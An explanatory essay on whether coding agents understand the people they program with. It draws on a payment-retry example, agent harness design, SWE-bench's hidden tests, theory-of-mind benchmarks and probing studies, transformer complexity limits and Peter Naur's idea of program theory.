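# Can language models understand the people they program with as well as a competent programmer does?

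## What a competent programmer knows about other people, and how a coding agent works

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend, and to use that to predict what they will do. Children develop it over several years, and adults use it all day, mostly without noticing. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, people seldom theorise about each other out loud, but their actions reflect a fairly detailed understanding of how others see things.

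Programming depends on understanding other people more than outsiders tend to expect. A programmer usually works on a request from one person, in code that another person wrote, and hands the result to a third who decides whether to accept it. Language models now do a good deal of this work. *Agentic Programming* (Fowler, 2026) describes developers who no longer type the code themselves. They instruct a model, which edits the files, runs the program, checks the test results and continues, often for a long time, before a human reviews its work. A language model working in such a loop is called a coding agent. These agents can plainly write working code, but it is much less clear whether they can form and use an understanding of the people involved as well as a competent programmer does.

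### A request for retries

Suppose a colleague at an online shop asks a programmer to add automatic retries to the payment client. The payment client is the part of the shop's code that sends charges to an outside payment provider. Now and then the network drops a request and the customer sees an error, and a retry would simply send the request again. The existing code looks roughly like this:

```
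def charge(card, amount):
    request_id = new_random_id()
    return provider.send(card, amount, request_id)
```

The quick solution is a five-minute change that puts `charge` in a loop and, if it fails, calls it again up to three times. This is what the colleague asked for, but sooner or later it will charge somebody twice.

The shop can't tell a lost request from a lost reply. If the provider takes the money and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the shop sees only a failure, and the loop sends a second charge. Payment providers commonly guard against this with an identifier like the one in the second line. When two requests arrive with the same identifier, the provider treats the later one as a repeat and takes no more money. But this function makes a new identifier every time it runs, so the provider treats every retry as a new purchase.

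A competent programmer has a good chance of foreseeing this, and much of what she needs to know is about people. The colleague probably wants retries because he has been looking at failed checkouts and wants fewer of them, so it makes sense to retry after a network fault but not after a declined card. He never said that customers must not be charged twice, and he would be surprised if someone asked. The original author assumed that one call to `charge` meant one purchase, which was true when she wrote the code. The line becomes a bug only when somebody adds a loop, so the programmer has to work out this unwritten assumption and notice that her own change makes it false.

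The reviewer will reject a hand-written retry loop if the project already has a standard way of retrying, and he will want a test in which the provider takes the money but the reply gets lost. A test in which the first attempt simply fails would also pass on the broken version. Somebody reading this code in two years will find the identifier oddly far from the place that uses it and move it back, unless a one-line comment explains why it was moved.

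She can't infer some things, such as how long a customer may wait while the shop retries a payment. She can pick ten seconds and mention it when she hands over the work. The provider's documentation will tell her whether it recognises repeats for every kind of payment. If it doesn't for bank transfers, someone has to choose between occasional failed payments and occasional double charges. That choice belongs to her colleague, so she should ask before writing any code.

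The example is invented but the pattern is ordinary. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a test for coding agents from a company that sells one, lists the constraints that users recurrently leave unstated: reuse what the project already has, follow its conventions, write tests that actually catch bugs. It also checks whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place finds the same bug in a sibling piece of code. (Here, the function that issues refunds would be worth a look.)

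An agent can also fail by inferring too much. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer who blogs as ezyang imagines asking an agent for a command-line calculator and getting an automated test suite, crash reporting and usage tracking as well. Those additions would be absurd for a throwaway script, but leaving out the test suite would be negligent if the program were about to be released to users. The request is worded the same way in both cases, so the agent can tell them apart only by the situation.

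The payment example involves four abilities, and a programmer or an agent can have some without the others. The first is inferring what people want, in this case that "add retries" means "fewer failed checkouts, and no double charges". The second is remembering it, so that the rule about double charges still holds next month, when someone asks for a change to subscriptions. The third is acting on it, by writing code that respects the rule. Van Duijn and colleagues report that language models can often predict what another party will do and then fail to adjust their own behaviour. They borrow an illustration from Matthew Riemer and colleagues, in which a rock-paper-scissors player correctly says that the opponent always plays rock, and then plays scissors. The fourth ability is noticing when one doesn't know something, which leads the programmer to ask her colleague about the bank transfers.

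### How well people read each other

It is fair to compare language models with a competent person, and people are worse at understanding others than they think. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective helps people understand that person. In a survey of 336 people, about 68% predicted that it would, but the experiments found no consistent evidence that it did.

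For their last experiment, the most useful one here, they recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Predictors who used whatever strategy they liked got 4.9 of the 20 exactly right, compared with just under three for picking answers at random. Those who first spent five minutes imagining and writing about a day in their partner's life got 4.0, while those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.6.

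Counting only exact answers is a harsh measure, since someone who is one point off has understood a fair amount. The average error was about one and a half points without asking and 0.9 with it. Still, two details bear on programming. When predictors could ask about only half of the statements, they improved on that half and not on the rest. Eyal and colleagues used statements that have little to do with one another, so this result may understate how much asking helps in software, where one answer often settles several other questions. The predictors also had almost no idea how well they were doing. Across all groups, they believed they had 13.7 answers right when they had 6.2, and those who had asked rated their confidence about the same as those who had guessed. A later review by Epley and Eyal, *Through a looking glass, darkly*, suggests that the most widely effective way to understand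 people accurately is to ask them.

Good figures for how often professional developers misread a requirement are hard to find. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives an indirect one. (SWE-bench is a test for coding agents, and PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code.) METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a human or a machine had written each change, and they accepted 68% of the 47.

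So nearly a third of the human changes that had already passed review failed a second review. This is a good reason not to hold an agent to a standard of 100%, but it doesn't measure how often programmers misread what was wanted. Some of the failures must be down to taste, and the maintainers rated about 85% of these changes as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable.

### Inside a coding agent

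A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and produces more tokens. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights normally stay the same while people use the model.

On its own, a model can only return text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness is the core of the agent's tooling, which is all the software around the model, including file search, test runners, memory, and links to tickets and chat.

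*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, facts about the working directory and, at the end, the user's message. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is text naming a command to run. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model responds with a message, which returns control to the user. For the payment request, the calls might search the project for "payment", open the file that contains `charge`, write the loop, run the tests, and fix whatever broke.

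Each of these requests must contain everything the model needs. The model can use the contents of a file it opened a minute ago only because the harness has put them into the prompt again, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, which limits the number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own output. Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the whole window.

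The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with something shorter once the prompt passes a certain length. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the replacement is a summary that keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If the colleague mentioned early on that refunds were off limits, the summary may leave that out.

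Even less of the conversation outlasts the session. A new Claude Code session starts without the old history unless the user reopens an earlier one. Only what is on disk carries over: the project's files and the record of past changes to them, the instruction file (usually CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) in which people write down the project's rules and conventions, and notes that the agent saved while working. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes load at the start, whichever limit comes first. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, the instruction file and the notes are in the window before the user types anything. The model's weights don't change between sessions, so the agent needs a written record of its past mistakes, whereas a programmer who caused a double charge last spring would remember it without one.

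In 2025 the developer Simon Willison described agents as useless without a skilled person who sets a clear task, finds the result unsatisfactory almost every time, and prompts again. Agents now work alone for much longer. If anything, this makes it more important that they understand people, because a person who steps in less often has fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding.

### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

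Several of the experiments on agents and their users build on *SWE-bench*, a set of 2,294 tasks that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) drew from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or a feature request) and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code with and without the human fix, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing.

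An agent gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole project as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It does not get the tests. When it finishes, the evaluators run the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. They also run tests that passed both before and after, to check whether the agent has broken something else. The agent resolves the task only if all these tests pass, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

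In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The following year OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The top score on that set had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Every leading model the company checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem description, for at least some tasks, so its training data must have included them. Many of the tests were also still unfair. Engineers audited 138 tasks that a strong model had not solved reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue doesn't mention, so a good fix that uses another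 name fails.

This shows why hidden tests are a poor measure of how well an agent infers what an issue leaves unsaid. No competent programmer would have guessed `get_annotation` either. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, issues and pull requests often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and contributors write their tests to check one specific change. The person who wrote the original fix could take part in that exchange, while the agent gets the issue and can't ask anyone about it.

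A pass also doesn't mean that the people who run the project would want the change. METR's four maintainers also reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the hidden tests. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR corrected for how strict they were with human work. Some rejected changes ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. METR does not take this as a limit on what agents can do, since the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

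FrontierCode 2.0 attempts to score acceptability directly. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and wrote criteria for whether they would accept the result. A solution that misses an essential criterion gets zero. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition says human intervention is needed partly because models struggle to infer intent and respect unstated constraints. That is probably right, but the score also reflects the difficulty of making large changes in large codebases, and the published total doesn't separate the two.

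### Three explanations in dispute

Suppose an agent gets the payment request and writes the loop that charges people twice. There is no agreement on what to blame.

The agent may have lacked the facts. Perhaps an old chat thread describes the last double charge, the provider's rules are on a web page, and a capable model would do the rest if the tooling put both into its context window. ezyang considers two ways to supply this kind of background. Someone can write it down, but they would have to do so again for every project. Or the agent can collect it, much as a newly hired senior engineer spends the first weeks reading documents and talking to people, though some of it may exist only in people's heads. Many researchers expect memory and tools to improve theory of mind over longer interactions, but Van Duijn and colleagues find the evidence for this scarce and mixed.

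Others think the obstacle is the architecture. If a model's weights never change, they cannot store what it learns over a year on the job, and models may use very long inputs badly. Better notes won't be enough if the computer scientist Peter Naur was right that nobody can fully write down their understanding of a program. On this view, an agent would need continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training.

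The fault may instead lie in training. Developers train models to be helpful assistants, and a helpful assistant adds retries when someone asks for them. ezyang observes that users would find it odd if an agent began by asking about partner teams and the organisation's priorities for the half-year, so even a model that could behave like a senior engineer may never get the chance. If this is the obstacle, the same kind of model could do better with different training.

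These explanations can all be partly true, but each would lead to different failures. An agent that only lacked the facts should stop charging people twice once it has the chat thread. If the architecture is to blame, the agent may work well within one session but lose track of the project over months. If an agent has the rule in its context window, can state it correctly when asked, and still writes the loop, it is hard to argue that more context would fix the problem.

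## Tests of whether language models track false beliefs

A programmer who calls a colleague's function needs to know what it does and, often, what the colleague thinks it does, which may be different. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people, mostly young children, can distinguish what is true from what someone else believes. Researchers now give language models the same kind of test.

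### Sally's marble and Dana's timeout

In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child who has been watching must say where she will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, since Sally didn't see the move. Younger children tend to point at the box. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, trace the design to a 1983 study by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner and say children develop the ability between four and six.

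Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had not moved the marble, a child could answer correctly just by knowing where it is, without considering what Sally believes.

Shared code produces this situation all the time. In the following invented example, Dana reads a function on Monday, Sam changes it on Tuesday while she is away, and on Wednesday she writes a line that uses it:

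```
# Monday
def timeout():
    return 30          # seconds

# Tuesday, after Sam's change
def timeout():
    return 30_000      # milliseconds

# Wednesday, Dana's new line
time.sleep(timeout())
```

Python's `time.sleep` takes seconds. Dana expects a pause of half a minute, and the program will stop for more than eight hours. Anyone who reads the current code can predict the eight hours, but to predict what Dana expects, one has to keep track of who saw which version. (The author of the payment client is in the same position once somebody adds a retry loop.)

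An agent could show that it has kept track of Dana's belief by answering a question, such as how long she thinks the pause will be. The early tests used only questions. An agent could also show it by how it acts. If Sam asks it to switch the function to milliseconds, it might rename the function `timeout_ms`, so that Dana's line fails at once and she finds out why.

### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

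Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tested 11 language models with stories like Sally's. A model might have memorized published stories from its training data, so he had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do, according to Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*.

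*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) had already criticized an early version of this work, which relied on the older GPT-3.5. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still attributed the false belief to her. Several other small changes had the same effect. Ullman argued that a few clear failures like these should count for more than a high average score.

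That rule is strict, but it is fair for testing whether a model works from the principle that people know what they see. A model that did shouldn't fail when the bag is transparent, so even one such failure is informative. The rule is less fair for comparing models with people, because people also make mistakes.

The failure may also have had less to do with beliefs than it seemed. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story one small step at a time to find where models went wrong. Models often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is inside. Keller and Eisenmann report that stating this explicitly removed many of the errors. A coding agent could fail similarly, for instance by not inferring that a developer who has been on leave won't have read the team's chat messages.

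*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports this period's largest comparison of models with people, in which 1,907 people and two families of models took a set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, both people and models scored close to the maximum on the false-belief stories, so those stories could no longer be used to distinguish them.

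GPT-4 did badly at spotting a faux pas, in which a character says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could make the inference but was extremely reluctant to commit to a conclusion. This matters for programming because an agent that suspects a programmer is wrong about a value's units can only help her if it tells her.

Critics objected that GPT-4's training data probably included many of these published tests. Keller and Eisenmann describe a benchmark that avoids this problem by using newly written questions. GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on it. By the end of 2024, the best models could usually predict where a person with a false belief would look for an object, but researchers still disagreed about how the models did it.

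### Right answers with wrong beliefs behind them

A model can answer a question about one character's belief correctly and still be wrong about what else the characters believe. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, therefore ask models to list everything each character in a story believes. In their example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but then record that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob has no reason to think this, because he didn't see her move it.

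The benchmark has 895 short stories and 22,343 belief statements. Each model first extracts the beliefs from a story. It then gets a reference list and labels each statement in seven ways, including whether the belief is true, how the character came by it and who else has access to the information. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best extraction score, 61.6 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at labelling, with 86% of labels correct. Models were better at extracting the facts of a story than at assigning beliefs to particular characters. They were also fairly weak at identifying who had access to a piece of information, with scores from 56% to 75%.

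I wouldn't read much into the absolute extraction scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged which statements matched them. When the researchers used a different judge, the scores rose by 14 to 19 points. The main results also don't include a human score, and two people asked to list every belief in a story would surely produce different lists.

Comparing results across tasks is more useful. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, ranked second of nine models at extracting beliefs but last at answering ordinary questions about the same stories. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but said that a character knew about an event that happened while they were absent. An agent that made this mistake about Dana would assume she knew about Tuesday's change and see no reason to warn her.

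### Stating a belief and acting on it

Matthew Riemer and colleagues make a more basic criticism in a position paper, arguing that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for large language models. They distinguish between literal and functional theory of mind. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) explains literal theory of mind as the ability to track or predict what others think and do, and functional theory of mind as the ability to turn correct inferences into sensible decisions. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who correctly predicts that their opponent will play rock but then plays scissors has only literal theory of mind.

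Tests that ask children questions can ignore the difference between predicting what someone will do and acting on that prediction, because a child who says Sally will look in the basket would presumably also wait for her there. Researchers have been criticized for assuming the same of language models without checking. Three studies from 2026 test this assumption by making the model act.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reverse the Sally story by having the model bring about a belief. For example, Olivia must end up in the conference room, believing that the laptop is in the desk drawer when it is in the filing cabinet. The model can move people and objects but can't tell anyone anything. One solution is to put the laptop in the drawer while Olivia watches, send her to the conference room, and then move the laptop to the cabinet.

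Slater and colleagues made 600 tasks by placing each of 120 goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Some goals combine up to three such situations, and some involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. For every task, they also generated a story in which the goal has already come about, and asked the models questions about it. Each model therefore gets separate scores for stating beliefs and for producing them, on matching problems. Forty people recruited online did only the acting version, by dragging figures around a screen.

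Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved at least one false belief. The results on those were:

| | Answered every question correctly | Brought the beliefs about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 (84%) | 148 (34%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 356 (81%) | 160 (36%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 355 (81%) | 209 (48%) |
| GPT-5 | 338 (77%) | 350 (80%) |
| People | did not take this version | about 241 (55%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe. In 238 cases it answered every question correctly and then failed to produce the beliefs. Some of these failures must come from planning, since the acting version takes many steps and all the goals have to hold at the end. Planning probably doesn't explain all of them, because the model achieved 69% of the goals that involved only true beliefs. But that comparison is imperfect, since hiding something from a character usually takes extra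 moves.

GPT-5 doesn't show this gap. It failed 62 tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, but succeeded at 74 whose questions it had got wrong, so its answers barely predict whether it will succeed at a task. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, but they suggest that models trained heavily as agents may cope better when a problem is presented as a task.

GPT-5 also did much better than people at producing false beliefs, but both succeeded nearly nine times in ten at producing true ones. The people had passed two practice tasks, but they were ordinary online participants with one attempt at each problem, and Slater and colleagues expect motivated experts to do better. People's success rate on false beliefs hardly changed between settings, while the rates for GPT-5 and the other capable models varied more. The underlying problems were identical, so a model that reasoned only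 about who saw what should do equally well whether the setting was a hospital or a wedding.

### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* tests two copies of a model on a cooperative task. Each copy gets a profession, and both get the same four words. They win if they pick the same word without communicating. To do this, they need to find a Schelling point, an option that people converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious.

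Suppose one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". If both know both professions, they should choose "stitches", which suits both. If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, the surgeon can't tell that "stitches" suits both, so the tailor should set aside his own associations and choose "scalpel". If neither knows the other's profession, Rocca and colleagues argue for "bicycle", the only word they can choose without knowing either profession. In every version, the prompt states exactly who knows what.

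They tested 14 models on ten such pairs, with three levels of knowledge and three styles of prompt, for 90 games per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other models chose it only 20% to 30% of the time, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew anything about the other, almost every model failed unless the prompt included an instruction to think about what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

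Most of these models are small, so the low scores are better evidence about them than about the models in today's coding agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the word lists, which may have helped it. There is no human comparison. This is a real weakness in the "bicycle" case, because whether a word is a Schelling point depends on what people would actually pick, and no tailors were tested.

Many failures came from a mistake about what the partner knew. In many others, the model's written reasoning was right about what both players knew, but the model still chose the wrong word.

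### Playing against an opponent who adapts

Psychologists also use the word "mentalization" for inferring others' beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures it with two games, using 251 people and 2,099 runs of various models.

In the inspection game, the participant plays an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to what the employee seems to expect. Over 150 rounds, 67 people averaged 0.545 points per round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371 because it shirked about 95% of the time, whatever the employer did.

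When the prompt made GPT-4.1 predict the employer's move before choosing, its score rose to 0.556. Its predictions were better than chance, so it had an ability that it didn't use until prompted. This looks like another case of the literal and functional gap, with a simple remedy. However, some of the improvement must come from no longer repeating the same move, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with the same prompt even though its predictions were worse than chance.

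The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three programs. The simplest does not model the player, the next predicts the player's move, and the most sophisticated also accounts for the player predicting its move. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

People had three seconds for each move and had to remember the earlier rounds, while GPT-5 had the record of play in its prompt and could reason before answering. Coding agents get the same advantages, so the handicap on people matters less for predicting what agents can do than it would in a study of minds. A more important limitation is that all three opponents were programs following a fixed rule, and a colleague is harder to work out in 40 rounds.

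### How a model keeps beliefs and facts apart

Researchers have also looked for beliefs inside the model. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, in each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from these numbers. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reviews earlier work of this kind. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues read characters' beliefs from the activations, and changed the beliefs a model reported by altering those activations. Bortoletto and colleagues found that information about what is true appears in the earliest layers, and information about what a character believes appears in later ones.

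In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues worked out how a model gets from a story to a character's belief. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model gives each character, object and drink an internal tag that works roughly like an order number, marking the first character, the first object, and so on. It stores the tags for Bob and the bottle together at the word "beer". When a question asks what Bob thinks is in the bottle, the model uses the tags for "Bob" and "bottle" to find the matching place and retrieve "beer". If the story mentions that Bob watched Carla, another tag links him to her, and the model can also retrieve what she did.

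They call this a lookback because the model goes back to the earlier text when it reaches the question, rather than keeping a finished list of Bob's beliefs as it reads.

Steele and colleagues use a simpler text, in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is actually red. A capable model answers "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. To find where a model distinguishes Anna's belief from the cup's actual colour, they study versions of three open models, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2. They run the model on two texts that differ in the colour, copy a small component of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If copying a component changes "blue" to "red", that component carries the colour.

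One such component, which Steele and colleagues call the value slot, carries the colour but not whose colour it is. A component they found by changing answers about Anna's belief worked almost as well for changing answers about the real cup (87% to 95% of the full effect). The model selects between belief and reality in a separate mechanism at the end of the question, which they call a router. They took the router component from a text about another character's belief, which involved a different object in a different colour, and copied it into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. In every case, the model then gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour from the other text. Copying the router had therefore changed which colour the model looked up, without bringing in a new one.

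The model also uses this mechanism in normal operation. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2 and changed nothing else, the model's accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero.

In another experiment, which is close to Dana's case, the text didn't state the character's belief, so the model had to derive it from what she saw. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint it. Swapping which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about what the character could see almost never changed the answer.

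This is good evidence that models do more than match the wording of familiar stories. Steele and colleagues varied the sentence order and put two colours in each text, so a model could not succeed by copying the last colour or the only colour mentioned. At least in these models, something in the computation separates what a character believes from what is true.

A model that has such a representation may not use it whenever it would help. Steele and colleagues found that a probe could perfectly distinguish beliefs from facts using the activations at the colour word, but the component there that controls the answer did not respond to the difference. Information can therefore be present in the activations without affecting the output as one would expect. Their models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, the texts were two or three sentences long, and every answer was a colour. None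 of the experiments required the model to predict what Anna would do next, or to act on that prediction. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of this should be called "belief".

### A limit on tracking changes in one pass

A lookback needs several layers, and every model has a fixed number of them. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have studied what this implies for transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes its input tokens in parallel, one layer after another, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces the next token, however long the text is.

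Some problems seem to need more steps as they get longer. For example, if a ball is under one of five cups and each instruction in a list rearranges the cups, the obvious way to find the ball is to update its position after each instruction. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with realistic limits on numerical precision can solve, in a single pass, only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Tracking the ball is among the hardest problems in a class called NC1. If NC1 is larger than TC0, as most complexity theorists believe, no fixed transformer can find the ball in one pass for lists of every length.

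Tracking who believes what through a long series of events can be the same kind of problem. Each change to the code updates the facts, and also the beliefs of anyone who saw it.

Writing out its reasoning eases this limit by letting the model do more steps in sequence. If the model writes down where the ball is after each instruction, that note serves as working memory. It becomes part of the input, and the next token gets a fresh pass through all the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that the benefit depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the extra steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve problems like the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, a transformer can solve everything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time,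 which is the usual definition of what computers can solve efficiently.

The one-pass limit doesn't show that coding agents can't understand people. It concerns inputs of unlimited length and doesn't imply that any particular model fails on a story with four events, or even four hundred. Coding agents also write out reasoning and run programs, so they rarely depend on a single pass. But the theorem about written steps assumes that the model writes down the right things. When an agent converts the function to milliseconds on Tuesday, nothing prompts it to note that Dana still expects seconds.

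### From a story to a codebase

A false-belief story gives the model everything it needs in a few sentences, followed by the question. In Dana's project, some of the facts are missing and nobody poses the question. The change history shows that Sam edited the function on Tuesday, but no file records that Dana read the old version on Monday or that she was away. An agent would have to think of inferring this from when she last worked on related code. Finding the relevant line in a very long input is a separate difficulty. If another agent were working on the same code, the first would also have to predict its actions, which models often fail to do in the CooperBench test.

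The people in these tests are also unusually simple. In the world Slater and colleagues built, characters believe only what they observe and go wherever the model sends them. Dana, by contrast, might believe the function returns seconds without having read it, just because most Python functions that deal with time do.

Most of the tests are about beliefs, but the payment request depended at least as much on what the colleague wanted. Slater and colleagues say their results don't show how models would handle desires or intentions. The characters also appear too briefly for a model to get to know them. At a 2026 workshop on theory of mind in AI, the psychologist Geoff Bird called for researchers to abandon inadequate tests. According to the workshop's proceedings, *ToM4AI 2026*, by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, he said the core of theory of mind is generalising about an individual's traits from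 one context to another. A story about Sally can't measure this ability, which programmers use when they learn that a particular reviewer always asks for a test of the lost reply and write it before she asks.

The tests do make it hard to maintain that the best models can't represent another person's false belief, or can't act on one when the task is clear. GPT-5 could do both in 2025, and newer models have since replaced it. If an agent built on such a model changes the function to milliseconds and leaves Dana to find out on Wednesday, the cause is probably something other than these inabilities. The agent may not have known what she had seen, or it may never have considered her at all. Slater and colleagues similarly expect real-world failures to come from other demands of the task, such as a model's need to monitor its own thinking, or from having to combine those demands with reasoning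 about beliefs.

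## Naur's argument that understanding of a program cannot be written down

In August 1984, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued at a conference in Copenhagen that programmers' main product is the understanding they build up while writing a program, rather than the program text and its documents, as people assumed. The talk was published as *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). Naur called this understanding the theory of the program (program theory, for short) and thought nobody could write it down. If he was right, an agent that has read every file in the online shop's project still lacks something it needs before it changes the payment client, and tooling that delivers more text won't supply it.

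### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished between doing something intelligently and having a theory of it. People who fish well or tell good jokes act intelligently. They notice and correct their mistakes and learn from others, but they may be unable to explain how they do it. Someone with a theory can also explain and justify what they do, and answer questions about it. Neither ability consists in following rules. A person can follow a rule well or badly, so if acting intelligently meant following rules, people would need more rules for following those well, and so on forever.

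Naur's example is Newton's mechanics. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration has the theory only if she also sees that the law applies to pendulums and planets, and can recognise other cases when she meets them.

According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things. She can explain how the program relates to the world, for example that each `request_id` in the payment client stands for one purchase. She can explain why each part is the way it is. She can also work out how to make a requested change so that it fits the existing design.

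The last ability matters most to his argument. Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all work. Some extend the design naturally, while others are patches added to it, and a user who only runs the program may notice no difference. Naur thought that only a person with the theory could tell them apart, and that a program's quality over the years depended on someone being able to do so.

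### The compiler and its second team

Naur's main evidence is a case involving a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group A gave group B the annotated code, written discussions of the design and personal advice.

When group B sent in its plans for review, several of the major ones made no use of facilities already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Group B instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Group B took the advice and finished a working compiler.

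Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without any help from group A. About ten years after that, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that additions of many kinds had made it useless.

Naur also describes a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it for years. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. The groups that ran particular installations had full documentation and guidance, but regularly had problems that the first group could easily solve.

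Naur concluded that a program is alive as long as a team with its theory controls it, and dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes apparent only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers have to learn the theory by working closely with people who have it, much as they would learn a musical instrument. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone. He allowed that a new team might, with great effort, construct some theory of the old code, but it would probably differ from the original and fit the code badly. He recommended letting the team write a new program instead.

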